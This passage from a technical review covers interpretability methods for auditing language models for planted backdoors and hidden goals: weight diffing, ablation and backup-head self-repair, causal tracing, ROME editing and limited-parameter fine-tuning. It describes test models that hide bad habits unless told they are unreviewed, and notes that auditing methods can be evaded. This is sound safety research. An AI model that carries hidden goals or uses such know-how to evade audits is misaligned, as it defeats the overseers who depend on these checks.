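The interpreter was also specific to the kind of behavior it was trained on. An interpreter trained on topics scored 1.25 at summarizing the news stories that other models had learned, and one trained on news scored 1.22 on topics. An auditor would therefore need thousands of training examples resembling the hidden goal, or a much more varied training set than anyone has tried. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) found a similar limit with a different method. A language model that read a one-page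 summary of the weight change found some kinds of hidden rules but missed most others.

As with activation oracles that read every layer, a correct answer doesn't show where the behavior is stored. Even the rank-1 adapters contain a separate change for each matrix, and the ones the team plotted were most active in the second half of the model. Together with the truncation results, this supports the limited conclusion that some planted behaviors need very few components in each matrix, although the changes extend over many layers.

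### Full fine-tuning

Researchers made most of these test models with LoRA, whose low rank limits the number of components in each weight change. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, so LoRA could be part of the reason the changes are concentrated.

The evidence is mixed on whether these methods work better on LoRA fine-tunes than on full fine-tunes. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor caught every triggered response in four of five LoRA models and 67 percent in the fifth. In three fully fine-tuned models, it caught 100, 75 and 44 percent. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, which uses directions in weight space to follow a model's training, also reports that monitoring worked better with LoRA. Goel and colleagues' interpreter, trained only on rank-1 changes, worked well on full fine-tunes of Gemma3-4B but noticeably less well on those of Qwen3-4B. The activation traces, by contrast,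 were slightly stronger after full fine-tuning.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) provides the best evidence that weight changes can remain readable. The researchers planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters, mostly with full fine-tuning, and compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs. One backdoor made the model mention whales, and another made it criticize Elon Musk. For each matrix that writes to the residual stream, the researchers translated the four strongest components into words. They used a refined version of the logit lens that estimates how later layers transform a direction.

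A word related to the backdoor was among the first ten on the resulting list in nine of ten tests with full fine-tuning and in both tests with LoRA. The researchers had to know the relevant words to calculate these scores, but an auditor could have read the same lists. The researchers also designed ways to evade each type of comparison, and no method withstood all of them.

Control models showed that some of these findings were not specific to the backdoor. The controls were trained on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. One backdoor made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and the weight comparison correctly ranked words like "sorry" and "illegal" highly. In the LoRA version, however, such words ranked just as high for the control, which had only been trained to refuse. The comparison could therefore show that fine-tuning had changed something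 about refusals, but not whether a trigger switched them off.

### Several goals and a diluted signal

In all five backdoored models, between 20 and 50 percent of the training examples trained the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues haven't tested smaller shares, and they expect that a large legitimate fine-tune could push the backdoor out of the strongest components. For example, if legitimate training changes a matrix along 20 perpendicular directions with strength 5 and a hidden goal adds another with strength 2, the goal is the 21st component, and an auditor who looks at only the first four would miss it.

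The original work on rank truncation includes a brief preliminary experiment on the test model that exploits reward-model biases, which gives some idea of what happens when a model learns many things at once. This model's weight changes had much higher stable ranks than those in AuditBench. With one component per matrix, GPT-5 correctly named none of the 52 biases. With two and with three components, it named three each time, out of a maximum of ten guesses. It also suspected that reward models were the reason, but only with three components.

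This is in tension with the idea from feature 30277 that the biases share a common mechanism, since one might expect a strong first component to carry that mechanism. But the model went through three rounds of training, and the strongest component may reflect something else, such as the style of the planted documents. A common mechanism could also need several components, for instance one to detect that an answer will be graded and others to retrieve information about what graders like. The experiment is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

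Each additional component an auditor tries may bring back some of the concealment. The auditor could use the stable rank as a rough guide to where to start, then question the model at several ranks. *Diff Mining* (2026), which looks for the words whose scores fine-tuning raises most often on ordinary text, notes that an auditor may face several unknown behaviors at once, many of them harmless. In that case, trying more components would also add more harmless differences to sort through.

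### Goals from ordinary training

Subtraction can only reveal a goal that the earlier version doesn't have. If a goal arose in pretraining, both versions have it, and it cancels along with everything else they share. If it arose during the long training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, the developer may have a suitable earlier version, but the difference will also include everything else the model learned in that period.

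Fine-tuning a model to have one behavior can also change others. When Google DeepMind's team compared the test model that secretly believes its user is female with the model it came from, their AI auditor never found the secret. It reported that the test model wrote shorter answers with less formatting and no longer mentioned being an AI when giving safety advice. The differences the team checked seemed to be real, but they were side effects of the fine-tuning and were more noticeable than the intended behavior.

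To study larger differences, researchers often train a crosscoder on two models instead of on several layers of one. This can reveal latents that only one of the models uses, but it can also introduce differences that aren't in the models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy comparison where the researchers knew which features the two models shared. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, the latents that seemed exclusive to one model differed from the shared ones in how often they were active, as they do in real models. With 4,096 latents for 450 features, this gap disappeared, so the crosscoder's dictionary had caused at least part of it.

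Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures, whose weights an auditor can't subtract. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends the method as a first step toward discovering unexpected behaviors, followed by rigorous checks. An auditor may not need to look inside the models for that first step. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a language model that compared the two models' outputs did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and tended to describe the differences in more general terms.

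No experiment has yet used any of these comparisons to find a hidden goal that arose by itself. An auditor without a suitable earlier version can fine-tune the suspect model further and see how easily it learns a suspected behavior, as *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) does.

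## Switching parts off when other parts can take over

A probe or a weight comparison can show that a model contains information about a goal, but not that the information affects what the model does. To test for an effect, researchers switch off a part of the model and observe how its behavior changes. If a behavior stops, the part probably helped produce it. If nothing changes, the part may be irrelevant, or other parts may have made up for its loss.

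### Direct effect, total effect and ablation

The direct effect of a part is the number of points that its own output adds to a word's logit. Researchers can calculate it from a single normal run. The total effect is how far the logit falls when they replace the part's output and let every later part recompute:

direct effect = u · (output of the part)

total effect = logit before ablation − logit after ablation

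An early attention head may have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because later heads depend on its output. If a head directly raises the answer's score, we would expect its total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, since ablating it removes that contribution and may also disrupt later parts of the model. If the total effect is smaller, later parts of the model have compensated.

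The result also depends on what the researcher puts in place of the missing output:

- *Zero ablation* sets the output to 0. Later parts may have come to rely on the part's average output as a constant, so a sudden 0 can do damage that has nothing to do with the information the researcher wants to remove.
- *Mean ablation* inserts the part's average output over a set of prompts. This removes whatever varies between those prompts and keeps whatever they have in common.
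- *Resample ablation* inserts the part's output from another prompt, chosen at random. The model really does produce such outputs, but any one of them can be unusual, so researchers average the results over many.

Zeroing a part also removes everything else the part does. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) therefore combines zeroing with activation patching to study heads that make a model agree with a user's wrong opinion. Copying in a head's output from a run without the opinion removes only what depends on the opinion. Zeroing the whole output answers the more practical question of whether switching off the head would reduce the agreement without lowering accuracy too much.

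### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known case of compensation comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, examined how it completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The team scored the model by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56.

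"Interpretability in the Wild" used mean ablation, which replaces a part's output with its average over a reference set of sentences. The reference sentences each had three different names, because the sentences being studied all repeat a name and averaging over them would have kept that clue. An auditor faces the same problem. If every prompt in the reference set gives the model a chance to pursue its hidden goal, the average output still contains the signal for that goal, and mean ablation leaves it in place.

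The team found three heads that attend to "Mary" and add points to it, and called them name movers. To check for further copies, they ablated all three at once, and the score fell by only 5 percent. They then searched the altered model and found other heads that now added points to "Mary". They kept the eight with the largest direct effects and named them backup name movers.

In the intact model, only four of the eight behave much like the original name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, and the remaining two copy "John".

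Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later measured this compensation in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. When they switched off the three name movers, the combined direct effect of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the score fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. They then repeated the ablation with the backups frozen at the outputs they had in the intact model, which lowered the score by another 0.57 points. Freezing the backups prevents them from compensating but keeps what they were already contributing. Switching off both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from switching off each group separately.

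The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found, which includes the backups, evidently leaves out some of the model's ways of doing the task. To test the circuit, they removed the same heads from it and from the whole model, and compared the scores. The scores stayed close when the team removed random sets of heads or a whole group such as the name movers. But a greedy search, which built up a set one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found sets where the scores differed by up to 3.09 points, or 87 percent of the original score.

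The team guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favors models that still work without them.

### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a model that Google DeepMind trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for compensation, although it may have contributed to the backups in GPT-2 small.

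The model has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. The researchers gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They resample-ablated one whole attention layer at a time, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and recorded how much every later layer added to the logit of the model's top answer. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more. The Hydra effect is named after the monster in Greek myth that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

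Part of the compensation came from MLPs. Late MLPs often subtract points from the top answer, and they subtracted fewer when the attention layer that had promoted that answer was switched off. Around the middle of the model, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70 percent of the lost points. The size of the compensation followed the layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23, where a straight line explained 92 percent of the variance. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from the MLPs.

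The distinction matters to an auditor because only the first kind involves a second source of the answer. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy output y = x + f, where x is an early part's contribution and f is a later part's response. In the first kind, f is 0 while x is working and supplies x's usual value when x is missing, so the later part is a backup. In the second, f = −x, so y is 0 with or without x, and x never affects the output. Ablating x leaves y unchanged in both cases, but the auditor can tell them apart by recording what the later part adds before and after the ablation.

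### Single heads on ordinary text

A whole attention layer is a large part to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of what models do. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models and measured the results on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens from a large training dataset. They define self-repair as

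self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next word and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 points and the ablation removes all of them, so that ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

On the 2 percent of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across models of different sizes. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the ablation. For one head in a model with 410 million parameters, the direct effect was often substantial but had no clear relation to the loss after ablation. An auditor therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every measured loss by a fixed factor.

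Some of the repair doesn't come from any later head or MLP. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the final vector by a scaling factor S, which is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head that pointed the same way as the rest makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it, the change is

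Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S is 2 percent larger than S′. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so normalization alone restores 0.29. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization restores about 30 percent of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. They treat this figure as a rough guide because they had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100 percent to get a usable average.

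This effect enlarges the logits of all words by about the same factor, so it can hardly change which word ranks first. It also matters less if the researcher measures the difference between two words' logits. If that difference is 4 points, the same 2 percent restores only 0.08. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. In one head that Rushing and Nanda examined closely, zero ablation reduced the scaling factor on every token, while resample ablation did so on 91 percent. Zeroing another head in the last layer sometimes raised the logit of the correct word, even though the head had been supporting that word. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the scaling factor fixed.

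They also traced the MLPs' share of the repair to individual neurons. In Llama 7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP, the most helpful neuron in the last layer restored at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. But the helpful neurons change from prompt to prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 percent of the tokens tested. If an auditor disables the neurons that compensated on one set of prompts, others may compensate on the next.

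Nobody has established why models repair themselves. One possibility, which Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, is that each layer corrects errors that remain in the answer built up by earlier layers. A backup would then be an ordinary head that can do the same job as an earlier head, and does it when the earlier head hasn't. This fits the finding that the backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, with no ablation. But some basic heads, such as those that continue a repeated pattern, don't seem to have backups, so an auditor can't assume that every part has one.

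### Compensation in larger models

The names task has since served to compare models of different sizes. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used six models from the Pythia family, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and split the result into parts:

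loss in score = contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − normalization

Suppression comes from later heads that lower the logit of a word the model is already about to predict. When the retrieval heads stop promoting the name, the later heads lower its logit less. The backup response is the net change in what all the other heads and MLPs contribute.

When the ablation removed 0.5 points, the smallest model restored about 0.55 and ended up slightly better than before. The largest restored only about 0.12, so a loss of about 0.38 points remained. Much of the difference arises because the suppressing heads normally subtract 1.1 points from the score in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so ablation can release little suppression there.

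This seems to make single ablations more trustworthy in large models. However, the team also froze the backups that had responded most, and then froze the suppressing heads as well:

| Parameters | Contribution removed | Loss in score | Loss with backups frozen | Loss with backups and suppression frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
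| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the largest model, the backups were still working, since freezing them increased the loss by 0.30 points, although the net change in the attention heads' contributions had been only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that changes in other heads may have partly canceled the backups' effect, but they haven't tested this. The compensation was also spread across more heads, with 34 accounting for 90 percent of the positive response, compared with one in the model with 1 billion parameters. An auditor who wanted to disable the backups in the largest model would therefore have to find far more of them.

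The team saw a similar decline with size in OPT, another model family. But 12 billion parameters is small for a current model, and the comparison uses only one type of sentence. It doesn't show that compensation keeps shrinking in the models auditors most want to examine.

### Causes that single ablations miss

When an effect is overdetermined, as with the two nodes that both copy the input, single ablations miss all of its causes. Mueller contrasts this with preemption, as when Suzy's rock shatters a bottle a moment before Billy's would have. Backup heads resemble Billy's rock because they have little effect until the main heads are removed. Mueller argues that in such cases single ablations reveal the main cause, but researchers can detect the backup only after removing that cause.

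The argument about preemption is somewhat optimistic. If a backup compensates fully, ablating the main part changes nothing either, and the researcher misses both. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, a follow-up that Mueller co-wrote, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that GPT-2 small comes close to this. They tested its strongest name mover head in two ways. Copying the head's normal output into a run with unrelated names raised the score by 2.58 points, but replacing its output in a normal run lowered the score by only 0.29. The head ranks first of 144 on the first test and twelfth on the second. Wang and colleagues had found it easily because they started from direct effects.

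Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference between the two results an interaction. It measures how much the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Here it is 0.29 − 2.58, or −2.28 when calculated from the unrounded results. A negative interaction often indicates compensation.

A backup that is completely dormant can be even harder to find. Suppose a main head adds 5 points to "chocolate" and a later head adds whatever is missing:

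backup = max(0, 5 − main)

A third head always adds 0. While the main head works, the backup also adds 0 on every prompt, so switching off either the backup or the third head changes nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can match an irrelevant part in its activations, in its effect when ablated alone, and in how sensitive the output is to small changes in it. When it does, an auditor can't distinguish the two using any score based on those measurements. Once the auditor ablates the main head, the backup adds 5 points and the third head still adds 0.

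Statisticians call a question non-identifiable when several incompatible answers fit the available data equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats overdetermination as the main source of this problem for experiments that intervene on a network. The researcher has to make different interventions, such as ablating the main head first, because collecting more prompts of the same kind doesn't solve the problem.

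It is less clear how often true overdetermination occurs, since Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) have since used tests in both directions to sort connections in GPT-2 small into AND gates, OR gates and adders. Removing one input to an OR gate barely changed the output, and the inputs nearly always came from heads with the same function. This is local redundancy of the kind Mueller was looking for, though in a small model. But the adders contributed much more to the output than the OR gates, which supports his view that most effects are additive. The proportions of the three types also depended on the search method, so Chen and colleagues can't say how common OR gates are in general.

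### How to search for the remaining parts

An auditor can start by testing each part with both ablation and injection, because either test alone leaves gaps. In GPT-2 small, ablation moved the four backup heads that most resemble name movers from ranks 4–12 down to ranks 15–128. Ablation ranked all nine heads that detect repeated names among the top 26, but injection ranked only one of them there, because their output is useful only when other heads are active at the same time. The auditor should keep any part that stands out on either test.

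The next step is to remove the parts already found and search again, as Wang and colleagues did. Gong and colleagues turn this into a score:

score = (effect of ablating the candidate with the main parts off) − (effect with the main parts on)

In the chocolate example, the backup scores 5 − 0 = 5 and the irrelevant head scores 0. A head that always adds 2 points also scores 0, because its importance doesn't change. The actual method measures the effect on the probabilities of all possible next words, so the auditor doesn't have to choose a word in advance. It needs about two runs of the model per candidate on each prompt, which is practical even with thousands of heads.

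On the names task, this score distinguished the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.94, which rose to 0.98 when the normalization was held fixed. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.67. The backups responded specifically to the loss of the name movers. When the team removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

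Results were weaker where nobody had mapped the backups beforehand. Across 12 tests on four kinds of mechanism, the score correlated positively with the measured compensation in 11, but the correlation averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, heads selected using the score completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they outperformed a simpler choice, each model's next-strongest heads of the same type, in only five.

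Searching for parts whose effects grow when other parts are switched off may also miss some backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups most like name movers had about the same effect on the score whether or not the name movers were working. Another backup lowers the score by 0.36 points in the intact model and raises it by 0.24 once the name movers are off, so its effect reverses but doesn't get larger.

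Testing parts in groups can reveal redundancy even when all the redundant parts are active, but the number of groups grows quickly. A thousand heads make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. At one second per test, the pairs would take almost six days and the sets of three more than five years. A greedy search needs far fewer tests, but it can only get started if ablating a single part changes the output. If two parts are perfect copies, ablating either one alone leaves the output the same, so the search has no basis for choosing which to ablate first.

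Ablating very large groups doesn't solve the problem either. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues lowered the score by 4.75 points when they ablated the 26 heads of the known circuit, but by only 3.68 when they ablated all 144 heads. The other 118 heads support the right name when the circuit is intact and push toward the wrong one when it is ablated. A more practical approach is to test small groups that the auditor has reason to suspect, such as heads that attend to the same words.

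The auditor should also vary the prompts. Mueller gives the example of two neurons that help a model name countries, one by detecting geography terms and the other by detecting political terms. They may look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but a wider set would show the difference. The choice of comparison prompts also affects the results. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the two names in a sentence, the ablation and injection rankings of the heads had a correlation of 0.92. When they used three unrelated names instead, the correlation fell to 0.51. Ablation would still have ranked four heads that help to detect the repeated name outside the top 26 when the names were swapped, even though that closer comparison looks more reliable.

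### From names and facts to goals

Nearly all these experiments concern names, facts and the next word of ordinary text. Two studies examine behaviors closer to those an auditor looks for, but neither gives clear evidence of backups.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examines heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Switching off the six most important heads together had only 0.17 to 0.24 times the sum of their separate effects. The paper interprets this as heads compensating for one another, but heads that are all switched off can't compensate. Backups would produce the opposite pattern, as in GPT-2 small, where the joint damage was 1.9 times the sum. A joint effect below the sum fits better with heads that depend on one another. If all six were indispensable, removing any one would do the full damage, and the joint effect would be a sixth of the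 sum, or 0.17. The measure may also have reached its ceiling.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports on a 7-billion-parameter chat model with planted triggers, such as a phrase giving the year as 2024. Making a single attention head weight all the words equally cut the triggers' success rate by 38 to 60 percent. The heads were in layers the researchers had already identified as critical. Other parts of the model evidently fell far short of compensating, so at least some planted behaviors depend heavily on individual heads.

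A goal is also harder to measure than a missing name. Direct effects and self-repair are measured on the logit of one word, but a model that exploits reward models might add chocolate to a recipe, leave out advice to see a doctor, or choose an odd variable name. An auditor would need a separate score for each behavior. In the test model built on these biases, researchers could ablate the heads that contribute most to adding chocolate, freeze the later heads that respond, and check whether the other biases also weaken. If the other biases did weaken, the ablated heads would be more likely to serve a shared goal than a habit specific to recipes.

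## What editing and retraining show about where a goal is stored

Unlike ablation, which changes a model only while the experiment runs, editing and retraining change the weights, where any lasting goal must be stored. But if changing one layer's weights changes how a model answers questions about a topic, that usually doesn't show that the layer stored the information. Researchers have tested this inference most thoroughly on simple facts.

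### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which uses activation patching to find the activations that matter for recalling a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give an example from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. It takes three runs:

1. *Clean run.* The model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers record all the activations.
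2. *Corrupted run.* They add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. *Restored run.* They keep the noise but copy some of the clean activations back in, at one position and one layer or a few neighboring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about Seattle those activations carry.

Repeating the third run for every layer and position maps where the fact can be restored. Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, the MLPs mattered much more than the attention heads.

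The team proposed that MLPs in the middle layers detect the subject and add stored information about it to the residual stream. Attention heads in later layers then copy this information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.

### Rewriting the fact

To test the proposal, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one weight matrix in one MLP. They used it to make a language model output that the Space Needle is in Paris.

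ROME treats the second matrix of the MLP, W, as a lookup table. An input pattern k (the key) identifies the subject, and the output v (the value) contains what the model recalls about it. The edit has three steps:

1. *Find the key.* The researchers run the model on about 50 short random texts that each end in "Space Needle". They average the inputs to W at the last token of the name.
2. *Find the new value.* They search for a vector v that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it at that position. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was, so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
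3. *Change the matrix.* They replace W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which inputs are common and reduces the edit's effect on them. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The added term has rank 1, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter.

For a small example without C, let W = (2 0; 0 2), k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 3). The old output for k is (2, 0), and the formula gives W′ = (0 0; 3 2), whose output for k is (0, 3). The input (0, 1), which is perpendicular to k, still produces (0, 2).

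The edits worked well on a test set of 7,500 facts. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more likely than the true one in almost every case, and in 96 percent of cases with rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more likely 75 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent before editing.

Edits also generalized best in the middle layers, where tracing had found the largest effects on average. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that those layers store the facts. But they also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, an edit should work in many layers that don't currently hold the fact.

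### 652 facts in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing one fact at a time instead of comparing averages. They chose 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and edited it separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. They measured success with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.01 to 0.98, the score is 0.97/0.99, or 98 percent.

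Edits at layer 6, where researchers usually apply ROME to this model, had an average score of 99 percent, and the average was above 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers far from layer 6, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing at layer 6 generally still worked. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of editing it there was −0.13, and the correlation at most other layers was close to zero.

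The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. Most of the explained variance probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest, since the other layers' averages are so close together. The failure at the last layer probably has little to do with storage. ROME changes what the MLP adds at the subject's last token, and no attention heads remain after the final layer to carry that change to the end of the prompt.

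Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored edits on rephrased prompts and related subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL or a second dataset. They also tried other kinds of edits, including one that erased the true fact without inserting a false one. These checks address the objection that edits which nearly always succeed leave little variation for tracing to explain. Across all combinations of tasks and editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2 additional percentage points of the variance, on a task that closely matched tracing because the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Of these tasks, erasing a fact is the most similar to removing a goal, and tracing hardly helped in choosing where to erase it.

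### Why an edit can work where the fact isn't

An edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Suppose the MLP in layer 10 adds 5 points to the score for "Seattle" whenever the subject is the Space Needle. An editor changes the MLP in layer 6 to add 9 points to "Paris" for the same subject. The model now answers "Paris", although layer 10 still adds its 5 points to "Seattle". This kind of edit works at a layer if the layer's activations identify the subject and later layers pass on what it adds. Many layers meet both conditions because information persists in the residual stream.

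Hase and colleagues summarize this hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they point out that swapping a transformer's layers usually damages the model badly, which suggests that where information enters the residual stream matters more than the hypothesis implies.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how an edit can succeed in the wrong layer. It shows that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has almost the same effect as changing the MLP's activations along a single direction. That direction has two components, like the diagonal direction in the earlier example with the numbers A and B. One differs between subjects but has no effect on the MLP's output, and the other can affect the output but hardly varies on ordinary text. When the researchers removed the component with no effect on the output, the rewrite scores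 fell below 0.001. The edit had created a new route to the output from information that was present in the layer but unused there. The researchers expect such routes to exist in most MLPs that lie between the part of the model that supplies information and the part that uses it.

### Editing truthfulness at random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with a disposition, which is closer to a goal than a fact is. Earlier researchers had used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. Adding a fixed vector to the output of those heads made the model answer more truthfully. Wang and Veitch repeated this and also tried 16 random heads. Editing the random heads often had no noticeable effect, so the heads chosen with probes looked special.

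To find the best possible edit at each location, the researchers then trained a rank-1 change on pairs of true and false answers, allowing it to write only through the chosen heads. At the 16 heads selected with probes, this worked about as well as unrestricted training. It often worked just as well at the 16 random heads. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and five were as effective as unrestricted training. None of the five had stood out in the probe results.

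Five out of 24 would correspond to about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads, though a sample of 24 gives only a rough estimate. The model can probably already answer either truthfully or untruthfully, and a well-chosen intervention at any of many points is enough to make it do one or the other. It is hard to believe that 200 heads each store a complete copy of truthfulness.

The fixed vector reflects only the activations that a head already has, whereas the trained change can learn from thousands of examples. That is a possible reason to trust the fixed vector more as evidence about location, but it is not an independent check on the probes. Wang and Veitch point out that the vector and the probes use the same activations, so a head with a poor probe also gets a noisy vector.

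### Whether a better location makes an edit more robust

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that localization does help if researchers look for the parts of a model that recall a fact. Causal tracing identifies the parts that affect the final answer. They suspected that this favors parts that turn a recalled fact into an answer in a particular format, and misses the parts that recall it. If so, an edit could change the answer to one kind of question and leave the fact available for others.

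They edited three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. To find the layers that recall the sport, they trained a probe at each layer and chose the MLPs where probe accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only those MLPs and compared the result with fine-tuning the parts that causal tracing selected, random parts, or the whole model.

Two tests favored the recall layers:

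- *Another format.* The edit used sentences to complete. When the researchers asked multiple-choice questions instead, only the models edited at the recall layers gave the new answer much of the time. Their accuracy was more than 40 percentage points higher than with any other choice of location.
- *Relearning.* The researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63 percent of the overwritten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20 percent after edits to the recall layers.

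Probes also recovered the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited with causal tracing, and least well from models edited at the recall layers. This is weaker evidence because the researchers had used probes to choose the recall layers.

The benefit varied with the task. When the team edited the model to associate every player of one sport with golf instead, most choices of where to edit worked about equally well. The relearning result comes from a single task, because the facts in the other tasks were either too easy or too hard to relearn, regardless of which parts the team had edited.

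Guo and colleagues confirm that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. They disagree with Hase and colleagues about what to conclude from this, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as a successful edit. Editing almost any layer works if the new answer only has to appear on the kind of prompt used for the edit. The location can matter when the edit must also change the answer in other formats and be hard to reverse. An auditor who edits a goal in one place should therefore test the model on tasks unlike those used for the edit. A model that stops adding chocolate to recipes might still recommend chocolate when someone asks for help with a shopping list.

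A goal may also be harder to edit than a fact. ROME edits a fact by targeting its subject, and Meng and colleagues note that the edit works in only one direction. Editing a model to place the Space Needle in Paris doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". The goal of pleasing reward models has no single subject to target, and it affects recipes, code and medical advice.

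### Retraining a random part of the model

Retraining can also show whether a model has a hidden behavior, even when auditors don't know where it is stored. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) measure how easily a model learns to display a behavior openly. They expect a model that already has the behavior to need less training than one that doesn't.

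The auditor collects a few hundred examples of the suspected behavior and fine-tunes the model on them, updating only a random fraction *p* of the trainable parameters. In the larger models, these are the parameters of a new LoRA adapter. After 100 training steps, another language model scores how strongly the behavior appears on new prompts. The researchers divide this by the score after training all the parameters:

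recovered score = (score after training a fraction *p*) / (score after training everything)

The division corrects for differences in how hard behaviors are to learn. The auditor then compares the result with the same model's results on other behaviors or another model's result on the same behavior.

The team first tried this on five small test models based on Qwen3-8B. Each had one bad habit, such as leaving out an obvious safety warning, that appeared only when the instructions said nobody would review the response. Five control models had trained on similar prompts but always behaved well. The researchers couldn't distinguish the test models from their controls using ten prompts designed to draw out a confession. After they trained 5 percent of the parameters on open examples of the habit, every test model showed it more than its control did. The examples never mentioned the missing review,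 so an auditor wouldn't have to know the trigger.

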